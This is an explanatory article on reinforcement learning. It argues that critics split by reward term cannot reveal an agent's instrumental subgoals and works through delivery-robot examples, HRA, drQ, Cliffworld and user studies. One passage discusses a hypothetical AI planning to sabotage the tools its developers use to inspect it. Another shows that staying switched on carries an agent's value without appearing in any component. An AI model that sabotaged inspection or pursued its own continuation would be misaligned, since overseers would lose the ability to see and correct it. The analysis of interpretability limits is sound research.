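# Why splitting value by reward source cannot label instrumental subgoals

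## Values, means and ends in a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and the task's designer decides what earns it. Many such agents contain a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the agent's present situation. These estimates steer the agent's behaviour, but they don't necessarily reveal its motives. An ordinary critic produces a single number per situation, and it can give the same high number to holding a key, or to staying switched on, whether the agent pursues these only because they lead to something that earns reward or has come to pursue them in their own right.

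### Reward, discounting and value

Take a delivery robot that earns 10 for dropping off a parcel and 5 for picking up a sample one step later. A state is whatever the agent can observe about its situation at a given moment, and here each state takes its name from the thing the robot has just reached. From a starting state A the robot fetches a key, goes through a door, drops off the parcel and picks up the sample, and then the run ends:

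A → key → door → parcel → sample

The agent receives the 10 when it enters the parcel state and the 5 when it enters the sample state. No other step gives a reward, so the total reward has two terms, one for parcels and one for samples.

Later rewards count for less. The discount, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every extra step of waiting. The robot's discount is 0.9, so a reward on the very next step counts in full, a reward one step after that counts for 0.9 of its size, and the next for 0.81. Apart from making an agent prefer sooner to later, discounting keeps the sums finite in tasks that never end: a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for this robot. The discounted sum of everything that comes after time t is the return:

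G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

The value of a state is the average return the agent would get from there on, and it depends on how the agent acts. If the robot took longer to reach the door, the value at A would be lower, because both rewards would come later.

Reward and value easily come apart. If an agent earns reward for being high up, then at the top of a slide, just before going down, its reward is high and its value is low. At A the robot is in the opposite position, with no reward yet and a good deal to come. Its values are easiest to work out from the end of the route:

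- sample: the run is over, so the value is 0
- parcel: the next step earns 5, so the value is 5
- door: the next step earns 10 and leads to a state worth 5, so the value is 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5
- key: the next step earns nothing and leads to a state worth 14.5, so the value is 0.9 × 14.5 = 13.05
- A: by the same reasoning, 0.9 × 13.05 = 11.745

The parcel state is worth 5 rather than 15 because the robot earned the 10 on the way in. Value looks only forward.

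### How a critic learns its numbers

That calculation used a map of the route and a list of rewards, and a learning agent starts with neither. It could finish a run, add up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and average the totals over many runs. Bootstrapping is quicker. It rests on splitting the first reward off from the rest of the return:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ[R(t+2) + γR(t+3) + …] = R(t+1) + γG(t+1)

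Averaged over chance, the return from the next state is just that state's value. So for a state s and the state s′ that comes after it,

V(s) = average of [R + γV(s′)]

The critic does not have the true V(s′), but it does have an estimate, and bootstrapping uses the estimate as a stand-in. After a single step from s to s′ with reward r, the critic makes this change:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

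The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and the better one available a step later. Similarly, a driver might expect a thirty-minute trip home but, after twenty-five minutes in a jam, expect another twenty-five. The driver can revise the forecast to fifty minutes before getting home.

For a fixed way of acting, and a critic that stores one entry per state, these estimates converge on the true values, provided that the agent keeps visiting the states and the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule. Nothing on the robot's route is random, so α can simply be 1. Starting with every entry at 0, the table fills up like this:

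| After run | A | key | door | parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 14.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 13.05 | 14.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 11.745 | 13.05 | 14.5 | 5 |

The first run changes the values of only those states directly before a reward. On the second run, the value of the key state rises to 9, which is 0.9 × 10, although the step out of it earned no reward. Value moves back one state per run, so the parcel's contribution reaches A on the third run and the sample's on the fourth.

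The last update at A took a reward of 0 and the number 13.05 and produced 11.745. The parcel and the sample do not appear in that arithmetic, and the key appears only as the label of the table entry that held 13.05. The critic stores the result but not the calculation behind it. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, a model of how brains choose actions, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) call this kind of storage caching and describe cached values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves". They contrast it with tree search, in which an agent chains together predictions about each step and so represents the particular outcome at the end. Tree search takes time and memory, and errors build up over long chains. Caching takes little computation, but a cached value does not change immediately when the outcome's worth does.

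Bootstrapping can even give a state a value that comes entirely from rewards that never followed it. Suppose an agent learns from eight short episodes, with no discounting. One starts in state X, moves to state Y, and ends without any reward. The other seven start in Y, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Y's value is therefore 0.75, since six of its eight visits led to a reward. Averaging the rewards that followed X gives it a value of 0, since the only visit to X led to none. Bootstrapping over the same episodes until the values stop changing gives X a value of 0.75, because X leads to Y, even though every reward came from an episode without X. This is probably the better forecast, at least if what happens in Y does not depend on how the agent got there.

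In the common actor–critic design, the actor, not the critic, chooses actions. It holds the agent's policy, which sets how likely each action is in each state. The temporal-difference error trains both parts. A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat the action it has just taken, and a negative error makes it less likely to. On the robot's second run, the step from key to door earned no reward, but the critic's estimate alone produced an error of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, which strongly reinforced that step in the actor's policy.

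Psychologists call this effect conditioned reinforcement. Their usual example is money, which people work for because of what it predicts. The effect can extend along a chain of cues. In Pavlov's laboratory, a dog had learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome that came before food. An assistant then showed it a black square followed by the metronome, without food, and within ten trials the dog salivated at the square.

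### Means and ends

An end is what a reward term actually pays for. A means, or instrumental subgoal, is a state, resource or condition that earns no reward itself but helps to earn reward later. The robot's ends are the parcel and the sample; the key and the door are means. (The parcel state also lies on the way to the sample, but since entering it earns reward it counts as an end.)

Chess has one of the clearest divisions between means and ends. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) assign a reward of 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other. The player then cares about protecting the queen only insofar as that helps to win. A critic trained on this reward would still correctly learn high values for many positions in which the queen is safe. Successful learning gives means high values, so a high value on a means is not by itself a sign that something has gone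 wrong.

Mistaking a means for an end can do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent must pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a large reward M. After collecting M, it waits a long time before it can try again. Suppose the designer's reward function wrongly assigns M/20 to the intermediate state. If M is large enough and the wait long enough, the best policy under the faulty function is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns a true reward of −1 on every step, the worst possible result. The error in this example is in the reward function. An error is harder to spot when the reward function is right but the agent's own values have drifted away from it.

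*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes someone who wants chocolate and pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket for it. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, they take the keys back out. On this account, the value an ideal planner places on a means depends wholly on its beliefs about what leads to what, so that value should change as soon as those beliefs do. The planner can store the value for convenience, but must be ready to discard it. For example, getting into the car is usually a good step towards the supermarket, but not if it means ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

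In the formal version of the argument, outcomes have utilities, and actions have expected utilities computed from the outcomes they make likely. Means are not assigned a separate value. A companion essay, *Lost Purposes*, therefore calls it silly to think that instrumental value might take on "a mathematical life of its own".

That holds for a planner that recomputes everything from its ends. A caching critic instead stores a value for the key, which stays the same until a later update changes it. People seem to be somewhere in between, and Yudkowsky grants that the human mind probably does not store the full history of how its values arose.

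Suppose someone puts on their shoes to go and buy candy. On the first few trips, they act from a plan, picturing themselves back home in ten minutes, eating the candy. After many trips, they no longer need to picture this. Putting on the shoes has itself become attractive because good things have tended to follow. If the shop then closes down, someone still acting from the plan leaves the shoes alone, while someone acting from the cached motive may still feel drawn to them, even though that motive no longer serves a purpose.

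Here, that leftover is called terminalized value, meaning value that an agent keeps giving to a means after the means no longer leads to the end. Any caching critic will meet this definition for a while. Suppose that both of the robot's rewards stop and the robot keeps running the route, again with α at 1. The state A holds its full 11.745 for two more runs, drops to 3.645 on the third and reaches 0 on the fourth. A smaller step size would make this take longer, and if the robot stopped visiting the route, the old numbers would stay in the table indefinitely. A value that persists may therefore just be out of date, and an observer would want to see it survive repeated experience of the broken link before concluding that the agent now wants the key for its own sake. Animals show a related lag. Daw and colleagues review experiments in which heavily trained rats keep pressing a lever for food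 that experimenters have since made unappealing.

### Two routes with the same value

The robot has a second starting state, B, from which it needs a charge instead of a key:

B → charger → hall → parcel → sample

The same parcel comes on the third step and the same sample on the fourth, as before. A value is a sum of discounted rewards, so it can be split into one part for each reward term. Each part follows the same rule as the whole and equals its next reward plus 0.9 times its next value.

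| State on the route from A | State on the route from B | Value from parcel term | Value from sample term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 8.1 | 3.645 | 11.745 |
| key | charger | 9 | 4.05 | 13.05 |
| door | hall | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| parcel | parcel | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| sample | sample | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the parcel part is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, because the parcel's 10 comes two steps after the first. The sample part is 0.9³ × 5 = 3.645. A split critic, which keeps a separate estimate for each reward term, would store these two figures instead of their total. Each figure is the same at A as at B.

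The two situations differ in what happens when the key or the charger is missing. Without the key, the robot at A can still take a detour that reaches the parcel on the fifth step instead of the third, and the sample on the sixth. Without the charger, the robot from B stops before the hall and earns nothing. The table doesn't show this difference because it has the same figures for both routes. A designer would have to record something else to find out that A's value depends on a key and B's on a charge.

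## The case for splitting a critic by reward term

Researchers first developed split critics mainly to speed up learning, not to tell a key from a charger. Only later did they use the components to explain which of several rewards an agent is acting for. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) gives the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. The car may be heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle, and a single value for the swerve fits both explanations. The designer often already has the missing information. For instance, the reward for agents that play Dota 2 is a sum of more than ten terms, including kills, deaths and net worth. Ordinary training adds these terms up at every step and passes only the total to the critic, whereas a split critic receives each term separately.

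### Why the components add up

Suppose that the reward on every step is a sum of n terms, R = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. The return is a discounted sum of rewards, so its terms can be regrouped by type:

G(t) = [R₁(t+1) + γR₁(t+2) + …] + … + [Rₙ(t+1) + γRₙ(t+2) + …]

Each bracket is the return from one reward term. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the value of a state is exactly the sum of its components, even if chance affects what happens next. The terms can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as the total reward is their sum.

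Split critics usually store values for actions rather than states. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The agent normally takes the action with the highest total. If the designer has given the terms different weights, the weights can stay outside the components. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a designer can then calculate the current policy's value under other weights without retraining the components.

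The algebra holds only if all components use the same discount and describe the same policy. The discount is easy to fix in advance. The second condition is harder to meet because the policy changes as the agent learns, and the main methods for training split critics handle this differently.

### Which action comes next?

When an agent takes action a in state s, receives r꜀ from reward term c and arrives in s′, the component for that term changes by bootstrapping:

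Q꜀(s, a) ← Q꜀(s, a) + α[r꜀ + γQ꜀(s′, a′) − Q꜀(s, a)]

This is the earlier update with an action added. The critic needs a next action a′ to look up a value for s′, and the three rules below differ only in which action they use.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function, and a central arbitrator that chose the action with the highest summed value. They found that the agent reaches the best overall policy if every subagent learns by SARSA (named for the state, action, reward, state and action in each update), which uses the action that the agent actually takes next. It does not if each subagent learns by ordinary Q-learning, which assumes that the next action will be the one with the highest value for that subagent alone.

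SARSA's weakness as a source of explanations comes from exploration. A learning agent has to try actions that look bad, and a common scheme has it act at random with a small probability ε and take the best-looking action otherwise. The learned components reflect the results of those random actions. The designer normally switches exploration off after training, so the components describe a worse policy, with random actions the agent no longer takes. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that lowering ε would not solve this. An explanation compares the chosen action with rejected ones, and the critic can't learn accurate values for rejected actions unless the agent sometimes tries them.

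For each component, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) uses the next action with the highest value for that component alone. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) aimed for faster learning rather than explanations. A component for one piece of fruit, for example, depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is there, so it is much easier to learn than the value of a whole board. On a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, HRA clearly outperformed a standard method that used the same network. It also beat human performance at the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

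The method is faster, but van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that acting on the summed values does not generally give the best policy. In the fruit task, their best version of HRA used a different target, in which each component's value is calculated as if the agent will act at random from then on. Random behaviour is an odd choice to evaluate, but because it is the same for all the components, their sum is a true value.

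Decomposed-reward Q-learning, or drQ, adds up the components and finds the action with the highest total in s′. Every component then uses that action, even those for which it is a poor choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted the rule from an earlier algorithm for teams of agents.

A small example brings out the difference. A delivery robot stands at a junction where it can deliver a parcel for 10, collect a sample for 5, or wait one step and choose again. Either job ends the run. With a discount of 0.9, all three rules agree that delivering is worth 10 and collecting is worth 5. They disagree about waiting:

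| Rule | Parcel component of waiting | Sample component of waiting | Total for waiting | Best-looking action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed SARSA, ε = 0.3 | 7.91 | 0.49 | 8.41 | deliver |
| HRA | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | wait |
| drQ | 9 | 0 | 9 | deliver |

Under HRA, the parcel component values waiting as if the robot will deliver next, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. The sample component values it as if the robot will collect next, which gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The total is 13.5, although the robot can't do both jobs next. Waiting therefore has a higher estimated value than either job, and the same is true at every later step, so the robot waits forever and receives no reward. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a state an attractor. It compares the problem to Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophers' story that dies because it can't choose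 between food and drink, but the problem can occur without a tie, as it does here, where one job's reward is twice the other's.

SARSA leads to the right decision, but its figures are for a robot that picks one of the three actions at random 30% of the time. Its sample component of 0.49 comes entirely from samples the robot would collect through these random choices. Without exploration, the robot would always deliver, and the correct figures would be drQ's 9 and 0.

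### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Laroche and colleagues had already analysed a rule of the drQ type. They proved that if every component has access to the full state, the separate updates add up to ordinary Q-learning on the total. The total therefore converges, because Q-learning is known to converge, but nobody had yet shown that the individual components do too. Choosing actions requires only the total, but an explanation depends on the components, and many different sets of components can have the same sum.

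Juozapaitis and colleagues supplied the missing proof in 2019. They showed that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, each drQ component converges with probability 1 to the value its reward term contributes under the best overall policy. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite).

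Standard convergence proofs rely on every update moving the estimates closer to a fixed answer. That fails for drQ early in training because the action with the highest total keeps changing, which changes the target for each component. drQ's proof shows that after a finite number of updates, the estimates do start moving closer to the right answer. Roughly, once the totals are stable enough that the agent's choices stop changing, each component is estimating its share of the return from a fixed policy.

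The theorem covers only critics that store a separate entry for every state and action. Most applications need neural networks, for which the evidence has to come from experiments. In Cliffworld, a small grid world where the true components are known, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that network versions of drQ and decomposed SARSA came close to those components but HRA did not.

MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI extended the approach to actor–critic methods. They give the critic's network one output per reward term, train each output on its own term, and sum the outputs when improving the actor. The actor supplies the next action for every output, so all the outputs describe the same policy. The researchers tried this on eight simulated control tasks with soft actor–critic, a widely used algorithm for tasks with continuous actions such as steering.

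Splitting the critic without other changes performed noticeably worse than the original algorithm. One cause was that the algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component made the total too pessimistic, so MacGlashan and colleagues instead took all the components from whichever critic had the lower total. They also used a training method that balances conflicting demands on the shared network. With both changes, the split version slightly outperformed the original overall, although its scores varied more.

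### Explaining a choice between two actions

Juozapaitis and colleagues propose two measures for turning components into an explanation. The reward difference explanation, or RDX, answers why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂ by subtracting their values term by term:

Δ꜀(s, a₁, a₂) = Q꜀(s, a₁) − Q꜀(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. Suppose a robot with six reward terms prefers a ramp to a corridor:

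| Reward term | Ramp | Corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Sample | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Punctuality | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Fuel | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Wear | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Noise | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 3.5 | +2.5 |

The last column is the RDX, which a designer would usually see as a bar chart. Such a chart becomes hard to read with a dozen or more terms, so the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) keeps only the reasons needed to justify the choice.

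The total disadvantage of the preferred action is 4 + 3 + 0.5 = 7.5. The positive part of the MSX is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs this total. The parcel's 6 is not enough, but the parcel and the sample together give 9, so punctuality is left out. The negative part shows why the explanation needs every advantage in that set. Without the sample, the smaller of the two, only 6 would remain. The smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 6 is fuel and wear, which total 7, so noise is left out. In words, the robot takes the ramp because the parcel and the sample outweigh all the disadvantages, and the parcel alone would not have outweighed the fuel and the wear.

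If the preferred action is better on every term, both parts of the MSX are empty because there are no disadvantages to outweigh. If the decision is close, the MSX may need every term, which makes it as long as the RDX.

### What split critics revealed in Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander is a standard test task in which an agent lands a spacecraft on a pad. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. Firing the main or side engines uses fuel. The task also has shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning before the agent has ever landed. Juozapaitis and colleagues split these into four terms, which reward a stable angle, leg contact with the ground, closeness to the pad, and low speed.

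The researchers trained agents with drQ and decomposed SARSA, and the agents learned to land consistently. The researchers were surprised to find that the shaping terms accounted for individual decisions almost entirely. In a typical decision near the pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted mainly of the terms for speed and distance from the pad. They saw the same pattern at other decision points. This is useful for a designer to know, because shaping rewards are only meant to help the agent towards the real objective, and an agent that follows them too closely may do badly wherever the shaping rewards and the objective favour different actions.

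The agent may still value landing highly, because an RDX contains only differences in value between actions. A trained agent near the pad may expect to land safely whether or not it fires the engine on this step. The landing bonus would then be large for both actions and cancel out. MacGlashan and colleagues draw this distinction with a measure called influence, which estimates how far the agent's preferred action would shift if one reward term were removed from the total. A term can contribute a lot of value and still have little influence if the agent will receive most of that value whatever it does.

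The HRA agent, by contrast, never learned to land. It left its engines off and crashed, and the RDX showed that this was because crashing early avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Its value components also included large positive values for terms that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, which had produced small positive errors early in training that bootstrapping then amplified. If the critic had given only a single total, there would have been little reason to suspect a positive number.

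### Do the components help people?

In these case studies, experts examined their own agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people who had never taken an AI course and were not studying computer science. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose which of four objects to attack. One group saw only the game. A second also saw reward bars, one for each of six reward terms. A third saw the game with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates. The fourth saw the game with both. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing it, and at the end they described how the agent made decisions.

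Participants who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the groups were pooled, people who had seen reward bars also did better than people who had not (p = 0.012), while the difference for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). But neither kind alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation, so the study is not clear evidence that reward bars are enough by themselves.

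The bars did help some participants find a real flaw. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. The researchers had trained the agent with decomposed SARSA, and during training it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random. With exploration turned off, it appeared to do so only when it had no other option, but its components still included the expected penalties, much as the robot's included the expected reward from an accidental sample.

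Prediction accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next and did not improve with practice in any group. At three decision points, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. Some people with both explanations complained that they had too much to take in, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked the narrower question of whether people can tell what an agent prioritizes. They trained several agents with different priorities in a highway driving simulation and in Pacman. One highway agent, for example, earned a reward of 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. They recruited 164 people online for each environment and, after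 screening, kept 127 for the highway study and 159 for Pacman. Participants saw either situations that the agent often encountered or situations in which its choice mattered most, with or without reward bars. They then compared pairs of reward terms and judged which one the agent prioritized.

Reward bars improved people's answers in both environments, whichever situations they saw. The differences were significant in the highway study (p between 0.014 and 0.018) and in Pacman (p < 0.001). But people with reward bars did not feel more confident or satisfied than people who watched videos of important situations.

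The result is convincing for this task, but the task suits the method unusually well, as Septon and colleagues suggest. Ranking reward terms is easier when a chart already shows the value of each. All the agents were also trained with HRA, so their bars did not necessarily match the rewards they later collected. People may be able to read an agent's priorities from such bars, but the bars may be unreliable as forecasts.

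### How researchers use the method now

Reward decomposition has become the usual way to explain an agent's action by the rewards it expects, though the field is still small. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found ten that explain actions by expected rewards. Eight of the ten split the reward into terms, and most of those eight also use another method, such as saliency maps, summaries of the agent's general behaviour, or a demonstration of what would have followed from another action.

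A more recent system, *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), removes some of the designer's work. It uses a group of language models to answer ordinary questions about a trained agent. If a user asks what the agent expects to gain from an action, one model reads the Python code of the reward function, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites the code to return each part separately. The system then simulates forward from the action and records the rewards for each part and when they arrive. It needs a simulator, but the agent does not have to be retrained with a split critic.

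Kim and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at set levels. The reward penalizes errors in each level and abrupt changes to the pumps. One of the system's answers was that the agent first concentrated on the error in one tank and later reduced the errors in both. With the best model and a few examples in its instructions, the system chose the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. That figure measures only how well it sorted the questions. Kim and colleagues assessed the quality of the explanations qualitatively, using examples.

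Proponents make fairly modest claims for splitting the reward by type. Juozapaitis and colleagues say it lets a person compare actions "in terms of trade-offs among the types", such as a faster delivery against the fuel it uses. They call the method "orthogonal and complementary" to splitting rewards over time, a common approach in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an agent breaks a long task into smaller ones. A designer who wants to divide the robot's route into fetching the key, opening the door and delivering the parcel would need the split over time.

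## The case that a split critic hides the means

A split critic cannot divide the robot's route into stages because its training keeps no record of them. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, an informal essay that proposes split critics as a safety measure for advanced AI, touches on the reason when it says the components would show which reward is the ultimate source of an action's value, "no matter how indirect the path". That helps a designer who wants to know what end an action serves, but it does not identify the means, which are the steps along the path.

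The essay gives the example of an AI thinking about its own thought processes. It may be planning to sabotage the tools its developers use to inspect it, or improving its reasoning in a way they would approve of. An ordinary critic can give both thoughts the same high value. With a split critic, the developers might learn that the value comes from a reward for following yesterday's command. But sabotage and better reasoning could both help carry out that command, in which case both would have a high value in the same component.

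### The argument in steps

1. Each component V꜀ learns by the ordinary critic's bootstrapping rule, with the reward from its own term c in place of the total reward.
2. The only thing this update takes from the future is one number, V꜀(s′), the component's value for the next state. The critic needs to know which state s′ is only to look that number up.
3. Two next states with the same number therefore have the same effect on V꜀(s). Once learning is complete, the component holds the discounted amount of reward c that will follow, but not the route by which the agent will get it.
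4. A critic with n reward terms stores n of these numbers per state. Adding a key, a lift or a charger to the environment doesn't add a component, because none of them earns reward.
5. Two states can have the same value in every component and yet depend on different means.
6. Any method that names the means from the components alone must give the same answer for both states, so it cannot be right about both.

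More than one algorithm uses the rule in step 1. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, use the same kind of update for simulated robots, some with ten or more reward terms.

Step 4 makes the conclusion plausible but does not prove it, since a single number with enough decimal places could in principle encode a long list of means. The proof needs two states with the same value components but different means, and the delivery robot has such a pair. Its parcel and sample components are 8.1 and 3.645 both at A, where it needs a key, and at B, where it needs a charge. A method that uses only these two numbers must give the same answer at both states, so it is wrong about at least one. The difference matters because losing the key only delays the robot, while losing the charger stops it.

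All four numbers are already exact, so more training would not help. Following the robot along its route would not help either, because the components of the two routes match at every step. The words "key" and "charger" in the earlier table come from a map of the environment. A critic that receives camera images would have no such names next to its values.

The two routes in this example are equally long, but the same ambiguity can arise for any route, because the components depend on how far away the rewards are, and another route of the same length can be constructed with a different means on it. For example, if the charger were one step further away, B's components would fall to 7.29 and 3.2805, and moving the key one step further away would give A the same components. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved a related result in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* for ordinary critics, whose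 totals cannot show which of several equally good routes an agent expects to take.

Splitting the reward more finely does not solve the problem either. Van Seijen and colleagues gave each possible fruit location its own component, but a fruit is an end rather than a means. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for extra points. A component for blue ghosts could have a high value near a power pellet, but that value would not identify the pellet as the reason.

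### A means that serves every end

The robot must stay switched on both to deliver parcels and to collect samples. If it shuts down at B, the parcel component drops from 8.1 to 0 and the sample component from 3.645 to 0. All of the robot's value depends on staying on, but no component has that name. A designer looking at the two bars would see only a robot that expects to deliver a parcel and collect a sample. (Costs work the other way. A robot that is off uses no fuel, so staying on makes a fuel component more negative.)

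Continued operation raises all the positive components, but so do other things. Suppose the robot at A has a 10% chance of breaking down for good on its way to the key. Both components shrink by a tenth, to 7.29 and 3.2805. If the robot instead never breaks down but needs one extra step, the discount of 0.9 shrinks both components to the same values, so we can't use them to tell a risk of breakdown from a delay.

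In the critic that Munn and colleagues use, a single flag marks the end of a run and removes the estimated future value from every component's update at once. MacGlashan and colleagues saw how large this effect can be in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with reward terms for moving forward, control effort and staying healthy. Ending a run early stops all three. Early endings were rare, so the critic predicted them poorly, and the resulting errors destabilized the basic split version of the algorithm. When the researchers removed early endings from the task, the errors shrank and the split version performed much more like the original. They suggest that the original had less trouble because rewards and penalties partly cancel in a single total. The components in this experiment all described the same policy, so HRA's separate optimization did not cause the wide effect of ending a run.

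An agent may prefer to keep going rather than finish, even when no reward term covers either. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network rewards the agent for acting like an expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal case in which every expert action earns a fixed positive reward and every other action earns nothing. If that reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the expert's route is three steps long, copying the expert is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. An agent that takes the expert's first step, goes back and repeats this forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The paper calls this survival bias. A critic component for the imitation reward would correctly have the value 5.26, but it would be labelled "acts like the expert" even though the agent gets that value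 by never finishing.

### Extra gold in Cliffworld

In the Cliffworld study by Juozapaitis and colleagues, the value of continuing seems to have been labeled as the value of a reward. The agent moves one cell at a time around a grid. Gold bars give a reward of 10, one treasure chest gives 1 and another gives 15. Going over a cliff gives −10 and meeting a monster gives −20 (−2 in the paper's illustration). Cliffs, monsters and chests end the run, but gold does not. Moving into the edge of the grid has no effect.

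The critic had four components, for cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure. The best policy goes around a row of cliffs to the more valuable chest. Agents trained with drQ and decomposed SARSA learned this policy. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, but then moved right, into the wall, instead of up, and stayed there until the run ended.

HRA's treasure component for that cell was similar to drQ's, but its gold component predicted extra gold for each of the three actions that did not end the run. After a move to the right, HRA's gold component is calculated as if the agent will go and get the gold, while its treasure component is calculated as if the agent will take the treasure. A move up ends the run, so the agent can no longer get any gold.

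Very little gold is enough to cause this mistake. The discount in the study was 0.99, so putting off the treasure by one step lowers its value from 15 to 14.85. Any expected gold worth more than 0.15 makes the wall look better than the treasure. At this discount, a gold bar worth 10 would be enough even if it were 400 steps away.

Moving right, left or down keeps the run going. HRA had no component for continuing, and it recorded the benefit as gold, the end that continuing would supposedly serve. This is an interpretation. Juozapaitis and colleagues present the case as an example of HRA's inconsistency, and the prediction was an error caused by optimizing the components separately. The agent never went on to collect the gold, and drQ predicted no extra gold. Cliffworld therefore illustrates a means being recorded as an end. The proof that correct components can leave out the means comes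 from A and B.

The same error can inflate the value of a location. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent with a wall on one side and a fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit is worth 1. With a discount of 0.9, HRA's total for walking into the wall is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, and its total for moving towards any one fruit is 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.358. So the agent stays where it is, and the advantage of being near all three fruits is labelled in the critic as value from fruit.

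### Comparing two actions

A designer can recover some of the missing information when a means serves only one end. Suppose the parcels are in a locked store and there are samples outside. At A, the robot can either fetch the key and follow its usual route, or ignore the key and collect a sample on the second step, which ends the run.

| Reward term | Fetch the key | Ignore the key | Difference |
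|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 8.1 | 0 | +8.1 |
| Sample | 3.645 | 4.5 | −0.855 |
| Total | 11.745 | 4.5 | +7.245 |

The differences show that fetching the key is worthwhile because of the parcel and slightly delays the sample, which rules out that the robot wants the key for samples. But the word "key" comes from the name of the action. If the robot also passes a charger on the way to the key and needs both, the same +8.1 covers both and can't be used to tell how much depends on each. Both differences are positive for any means that serves both ends, so their signs don't distinguish one such means from another.

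MacGlashan and colleagues found a clue of this type when they applied their influence measure to a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. For most of the run, the term for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, but this reversed when the robot was in danger of falling into a pit. A designer can use the reversal to decide when to look more closely, but still has to look at the scene to learn that a pit caused it.

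### Paying for the means

The designer could add a reward term for the means. If the robot receives a reward of 2 for reaching the key, the critic gets a key component, whose value at A is 2. But this makes the key an end, because an end is anything that has its own reward term.

The change affects what the robot does. Suppose the door is already open one day and the robot can go straight there from A. That route is worth 0.9 × 14.5 = 13.05. Going by way of the key is worth 11.745 + 2 = 13.745, so the robot fetches a key it doesn't need. A larger bonus can do more damage if the robot earns it on every visit. With a bonus of 3, going back and forth between A and the key forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.79, while finishing the route is worth 14.745, so the robot would never deliver the parcel.

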